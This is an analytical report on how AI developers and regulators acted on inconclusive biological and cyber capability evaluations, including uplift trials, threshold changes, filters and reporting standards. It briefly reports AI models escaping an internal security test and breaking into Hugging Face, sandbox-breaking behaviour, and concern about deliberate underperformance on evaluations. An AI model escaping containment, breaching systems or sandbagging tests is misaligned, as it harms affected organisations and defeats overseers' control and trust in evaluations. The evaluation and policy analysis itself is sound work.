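When a model working alone succeeds only at a high dose, evaluators should not dismiss the success just because they can't repeat it. Ten further failures would still be consistent with a success rate of up to 26%. A high dose is also rarely expensive enough to deter an attacker, since the simulated network attacks described earlier cost tens or hundreds of dollars a run.

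If the high dose comes from heavy human users, the quickest useful experiment is the earlier comparison of coached users with people working without a model. If 50% of the coached users and 20% of the others succeed, the experiment would need about 60 people per group for 95% power. Until it is done, any limit on prompts is a guess, because nobody knows how little use is enough to help.

When a model succeeds in only one domain, a narrow filter affects few legitimate users. If its burden is a tenth of a general filter's, the threshold for acting falls from 1% to about 0.1%. Amazon used a narrow filter after its radiological result. Evaluators should still check the domains where they found nothing, because a faulty test can hide a gain, as the incomplete instructions may have done in Zhang and colleagues' virology task. If a repaired test shows a gain, the developer should extend the filter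 to that domain.

When a null result has a wide confidence interval, repeating the same trial may be too expensive. At the Active Site trial's unaided success rate of 6.6%, ruling out a doubling would take about 460 people per group, even if the model made no difference. If 40% of unaided people can reach an earlier step, about 210 per group would be enough to rule out a 1.4-fold gain at that step. However, a model might not help with that step and still help people finish the harder work that follows.

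Existing records can often explain why tests conflict. For example, the reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues suggested, without a new trial, that the null laboratory result may partly reflect mistakes that newer models no longer make. That is a good reason to keep safeguards on the newer models until a trial has tested them. If the records don't explain a disagreement, researchers can give the same participants both kinds of task and see where the advantage disappears.

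## How developers and regulators have acted on inconclusive results

Since May 2025, AI developers have several times had to classify a model when their tests could not show whether it had crossed a capability threshold. In some cases they applied the stronger safeguards anyway, and in others they decided, on about equally uncertain evidence, that the model was below the threshold.

### Three precautionary classifications

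| Model | Evidence at the time | Action | What researchers learned later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | A small planning trial and other tests could not rule out serious help to people with basic technical training | Anthropic released it with filters for weapons-related requests and tighter security for its weights | Models of that generation helped novices with computer-based biology, but a laboratory trial found no clear gain |
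| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm | OpenAI treated it as "High" in biology and added monitoring and refusals | The same mixed results |
| GPT-6 Astra (August 2026) | OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity | OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls | OpenAI itself designated the model Critical 25 days later |

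All three decisions followed the same rule: if the developer cannot rule out the dangerous capability, it acts as if the model has it.

The evidence on Opus 4 included an uplift study. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The assisted group scored about two and a half times as high, but the groups were too small to show whether the true gain was modest or very large. Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the safety document it published with the model, reports that the company could not rule out serious uplift and therefore released Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards.

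OpenAI had warned earlier in 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices make known biological threats. When it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, it took precautions without waiting for proof that the agent could provide such help.

More than a year later, nobody knows whether either model had crossed its threshold. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues tested models of the same generation, and its result is compatible with anything from a slight reduction in success to a doubling of it. This uncertainty doesn't make the precautions a mistake, because a developer has to judge by the probability of danger at release, and neither company could have had the trial's results by then.

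Astra's case moved much faster. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for the model, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. Less than three weeks earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that models in an internal security test had escaped and broken into the AI company Hugging Face, as CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level. It began releasing the model two days later but gave only a small group of testers access to its full hacking abilities.

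In December, Astra succeeded on AISI's hardest simulated network, which supported the designation. OpenAI's caution in August had meant a few weeks of restricted internal work on a model that turned out to need the restrictions.

Ambiguous results can be resolved faster in cybersecurity than in biology, mainly because the claims are of different kinds. A few verified runs can show within hours that a model is capable of a hack, while measuring how much a model helps novices with biological weapons takes a trial lasting months. Developers should therefore expect precautionary classifications to last much longer in biology.

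### What the precautions cost and where they leaked

Anthropic's later experience gives some idea of how much a biological filter burdens legitimate users. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company made Fable 5 block about 85% fewer biology requests, to reduce false positives, but continued to block dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic recorded about 40% fewer biology blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1.

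If most of those blocks were needless, the original filter placed a large, avoidable burden on users, which supports Righetti's case for building filters early. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as its predecessor's, but checking that would require knowing how often harmful requests get through, which the fall in blocks does not show.

Developers can also make a precaution less disruptive to users, as with Fable 5.2. When Fable's filter blocks a biology request, a less capable model answers instead. Approved life-science organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model with looser restrictions.

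*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month gap in filtering that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. The company also downgraded its own verdict from February. Contractors are probably easier to identify than anonymous customers, but an assessment that assumes working filters is wrong wherever the filters are missing.

Some evidence of the threat comes from actual use of AI models. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the company blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support weapons development. This is far from proof that they intended to develop weapons. However, these users were scientists, while most uplift trials have tested novices.

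### Anthropic's two expert trials

Anthropic has run its own trials with biologists who have PhD-level training but no background in weapons or defence work. It asked them to write a complete protocol for producing a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Nobody in the later trial managed a complete one. Graders scored the protocols, which nobody carried out, and counted how many of 18 possible critical failures each contained. Any one of these would make the procedure fail.

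The first trial in the table tested Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and the second tested Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026.

| | Opus 4.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| People with the model | 10 | 12 |
| People with the internet only | 11 | 6 |
| Working time | 16 hours over four days | 16 hours over three days |
| Average score, with and without the model | 0.67 and about 0.34 | About 0.64 and 0.37 |
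| Ratio of scores | 1.97 | About 1.7 |
| Average critical failures with the model | 5.8 (5.6 in a later document) | 4.3 |
| Result that Anthropic would consider notable | Ratio above 2, or fewer than 4.5 failures | Fewer than 1.8 failures |

The ratio in the Opus 4.5 trial was 1.97, just below the threshold of 2. If one of the ten assisted biologists had scored about 0.1 higher, it would have reached 2. A trial of a model that exactly doubled people's scores would come out below 2 about half the time, so this result gives almost no indication of whether the model's true effect was above or below the threshold.

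Anthropic concluded in the Opus 4.5 system card that the model had not crossed the company's next threshold, which was then called CBRN-4 and concerned substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons programme. It acknowledged that this conclusion was less clear than it would like, which is hard to reconcile with its judgement elsewhere in the card that current models were "significantly far away" from the threshold.

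The critical failures are better evidence for the verdict than the ratio. Protocols with nearly six fatal mistakes each would not have worked as written. But a state programme has specialists who might find and correct such mistakes, and the trial did not test whether they could. Anthropic admitted that it had a limited understanding of these programmes, partly because the relevant information is restricted. The results are therefore much stronger evidence that the capability has not been observed than that the model lacks it.

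Six months earlier, the company had responded to similar uncertainty by strengthening safeguards for Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold. It kept the existing safeguards for Opus 4.5, although its case for ruling out a threshold was doubtful.

### A bar that moved

Anthropic replaced its biological thresholds in 2026. A model reaches the new CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds produce known chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can significantly help stronger groups, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19.

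In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic also moved the protocol trial from its tests for the higher threshold to its tests for known weapons, and lowered the cutoff for a notable result from 4.5 critical failures to 1.8. Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, few enough to count as an important signal under the old cutoff but far too many under the new one.

There is a case for the change, since the protocol was already published, one critical failure is enough to ruin it, and Anthropic had warned in the Opus 4.5 system card that it might revise the threshold. But a developer that changes a threshold just as its models reach it should report the result under both versions, because readers may otherwise think the model is safer when only the definition has become stricter.

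The comparison between models is also noisy. Biologists using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, one more than those using the older Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 may have been worse at this task, but chance or the shorter schedule could also explain the difference. Biologists using Mythos Preview averaged 1.3 fewer failures than those using Opus 4.5, only a slightly larger difference. Five runs of Mythos Preview working without a human averaged 4.0 failures, so the biologists added little or nothing to the model's performance.

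### Whether the verdicts on Mythos follow from the results

Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had reached CB-1, and applied the safeguards for that level. The results justify that decision. The model scored 0.81 and 0.94 on two long virology tasks where the threshold was 0.80, and 0.574 on a set of virology questions on which experts averaged 0.221. More than a dozen specialists rated how much help it gave on a scale from 0 to 4, and their median rating was 2, the level Anthropic had said would be a meaningful sign of CB-1.

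Anthropic judged that the model had not reached CB-2, relying partly on the same specialists' ratings. It had said that CB-2 would be plausible if at least a third of them gave the top rating of 4, and none of the 13 did. If a third of all such experts would give a 4, the chance of getting none from 13 would be about 0.5%, so the ratings support Anthropic's verdict by its own standard.

Anthropic's trial of catastrophic scenarios is much weaker evidence. Ten biologists each had up to 16 hours with the model to write a detailed plan, and graders judged none of the plans to be both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. Anthropic would have considered a single such plan notable. If each participant had a 10% chance of producing one, a group of ten would still produce none about 35% of the time. CB-2 also concerns expert-backed teams rather than individuals, and such teams could work for months.

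One automated test gave a contrary result. On a task of predicting and designing the behaviour of RNA sequences, the model on average outperformed three-quarters of 57 human specialists, but not the best of them. It had only a million tokens for each attempt, and larger budgets have raised scores on other hard problems. Anthropic should have reported how the score changed with the token budget before treating this score as the model's limit.

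By June, it had become harder to judge whether a model had reached CB-2. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and called the second judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models. It also wrote that an unprotected Mythos 5 could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors, which is very close to the wording of CB-2.

In its defence, the company says the threshold's wording was too broad. It had already conceded in the Mythos Preview card that the threshold, read literally, covered many existing models because they make such groups more productive in general. The company meant something more like continuous access to a world-leading expert. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on an updated version of the threshold.

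It is reasonable for a company to correct a badly worded threshold, such as one based on "significant help", which almost any useful software could give to somebody. But rewriting a threshold when a finished model is awaiting release defeats the purpose of setting it in advance. A company that does so should ask outsiders to judge the model under both the old and new wording.

In November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2. The newsletter writer thezvi quotes the system card's results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the participants' submissions without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The task allowed 16 hours, or about two working days. However, no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision but wanted to know how high the numbers would have had to be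 to change it.

### Tests that can no longer rule anything out

Developers often treat a model as probably safe if it fails an easy test that any dangerous model could pass. The test can't provide this reassurance once a model passes. Anthropic reports in the Opus 4.6 card that Opus 4.5 passed the lower bar on three of six computational biology tasks and Opus 4.6 passed it on all six. Two months later, Anthropic dropped these tasks from the Mythos Preview card because of new concerns about their instructions and scoring. The concerns may well be valid, and Anthropic says the tasks had played only a small part in its decisions. But if the scoring was faulty, the earlier reassuring results were unreliable too.

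Anthropic had a similar problem with its threshold for automating AI research. It asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Two answered that it already could and three that it probably would. Anthropic then contacted those five, found that they had misunderstood the question or changed their minds, and reported the result as 0 out of 16. It describes no similar follow-up with the other 11, so the reported zero is much weaker evidence that the model was below the threshold.

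The company did not rely on the zero alone. It said it was in a "gray zone" and compared the situation to its decision on Opus 4. It then prepared the sabotage risk report that its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. This was sensible, because the analysis takes little effort and is useful whether or not the model has crossed it. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi agreed with the release but argued that Anthropic's process for making these decisions was breaking down.

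Uncertainty can also change a risk rating directly. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

### Amazon's fix and retest

Amazon had a clearer result to act on, because the radiological plans in its study had met its rule for material uplift. Gupta and colleagues report that the company then trained the model on examples aimed at the kinds of help the study had identified, and updated the separate system that filters the model's content. Before wider release, Amazon tested the altered model under the same framework and found that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

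Checking the fix before release was right, but a small retest could easily pass a model whose fix had not worked, because the rule counts uplift only if it is statistically significant. If the original comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a certain gain, a retest with a quarter as many people would have only about a 29% chance, and a model as helpful as before would pass 71% of the time. A retest should instead have to show that any remaining uplift is below a stated limit.

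If developers train a model against the weaknesses a study found and then repeat the study, the fix can also look better than it is. The model may have learned to refuse requests like those in the first trial but still answer the same questions when they are reworded. A better check would use new scenarios and participants, and have specialists try to get past the refusals. The model may also still have the underlying knowledge. In that case, the retest measured the safeguard, and the original finding still describes what someone could obtain by removing it.

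### Reports that do not say what would change the conclusion

In 2025 critics complained that developers published test results and then declared a model safe without explaining how the results supported that conclusion. OpenAI reported that its o3 model matched or beat experts on most of a set of biology tests, but placed the model below its High threshold without saying what result would have put o3 above it. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on multiple-choice tests without giving human scores for comparison.

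McCaslin and colleagues found the same gap in many developers' reports, which often did not explain how the tests were run or how the results informed the company's judgement. A test is evidence for a decision only if some possible score would have changed that decision.

One of Anthropic's replies to this kind of criticism is that it sometimes doesn't matter whether a model has crossed a threshold. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic explains that it may give less detail on this question if the safeguards for that threshold are already in place. This is a good argument for CB-1, where Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, but it doesn't work for CB-2, where Anthropic didn't add further safeguards because it judged the model to be below the threshold.

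Another reply is that some judgements are hard to put into numbers. Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview could not replace its researchers, relying mainly on what a senior official had learned from staff and from watching them work. The company admits that the basis for such a decision is hard to explain to outsiders. Some results are also secret. The US nuclear security agency tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks but shares only general findings with the company, which does not publish them.

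Reporting has improved in one respect. Anthropic registered its thresholds for the Opus 4.5 trial in advance, and the Mythos Preview card states what result would have been notable for nearly every biological test. Outsiders can therefore see how close the Opus 4.5 trial came to its threshold and how far the threshold moved afterwards. But none of these thresholds commits the company to a particular safeguard if a model passes it.

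### The STREAM standard

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM to make such gaps visible. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and non-profit groups, and produced a checklist and a three-page template for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. STREAM covers six subjects: the test's relevance to a threat, its construction and scoring, elicitation, the model's performance, the baseline and the interpretation of the results.

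When developers report how they elicited a model's capabilities, they should state the exact model version and which safeguards were active, as well as the prompts, tools and limits discussed earlier.

If there was a human baseline, the report should describe who took part, how participants were recruited and motivated to do their best, and how their test differed from the model's. If there was no human baseline, the report should explain why and offer another comparison.

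To show uncertainty, developers should report an average or maximum score, a measure of its error, the number of runs and the results under other test conditions. They should also state which findings would prove their conclusion wrong, and whether they wrote these down before the test. Finally, they should predict how near-future models will perform, disclose how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and report any notable disagreements.

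McCaslin and colleagues recognise that some details could help an attacker. They recommend giving those details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishing that body's statement. This answers much of the objection about secrecy, because a company can prove that it set a threshold in advance without publishing the questions.

STREAM is used to grade reports of evaluations, not the evaluations themselves, so a company could score well by fully describing a bad experiment. The description would still be useful because outsiders could see that the experiment was bad. According to Gupta and colleagues, no report met all of STREAM's criteria when STREAM's creators applied them.

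The standard was designed for benchmarks, but many of its questions also apply to Anthropic's expert trials. The company states the task, the threshold and the average number of critical failures. Its written accounts give no margin of error for those averages, which is the most important omission with groups of only ten or twelve people.

### What the rules require

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with methods that reflect the state of the art. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, discussed earlier for its safety margins, is a voluntary way to show compliance. It covers all three of the main problems with ambiguous results:

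- **Rigour.** Evaluations must be valid within the test, relevant to conditions outside it and reproducible.
- **Elicitation.** Developers must use up-to-date methods to limit both under-elicitation and deliberate underperformance by the model. Where misuse is the concern, their effort must at least match what a realistic attacker could do.
- **Uncertainty.** A developer's report must justify its decision that the risk is acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

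The last requirement is close to what the critics wanted. However, developers send the full reports only to the EU's AI Office. They have to publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce the risk, so the public may never learn which result would have changed a decision. The chapter also sets no minimum sample size or statistical power, so the AI Office will have to decide whether a trial with six people in its comparison group is rigorous enough.

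California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and the results, and describe the role of any outside evaluators. The law sets no standard for elicitation, baselines or margins of error.

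It does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company might break this rule by calling a model safe after a trial too small to detect danger, but the exception would make a case against it hard to win. The company would face much less legal risk if it wrote "our trial could not rule out a doubling".

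New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. CSIS recommends going further at the federal level, with repeated testing of models that government agencies buy and new tests whenever a model's performance changes materially. It also recommends that developers disclose enough about their methods and limitations for an auditor to check them.
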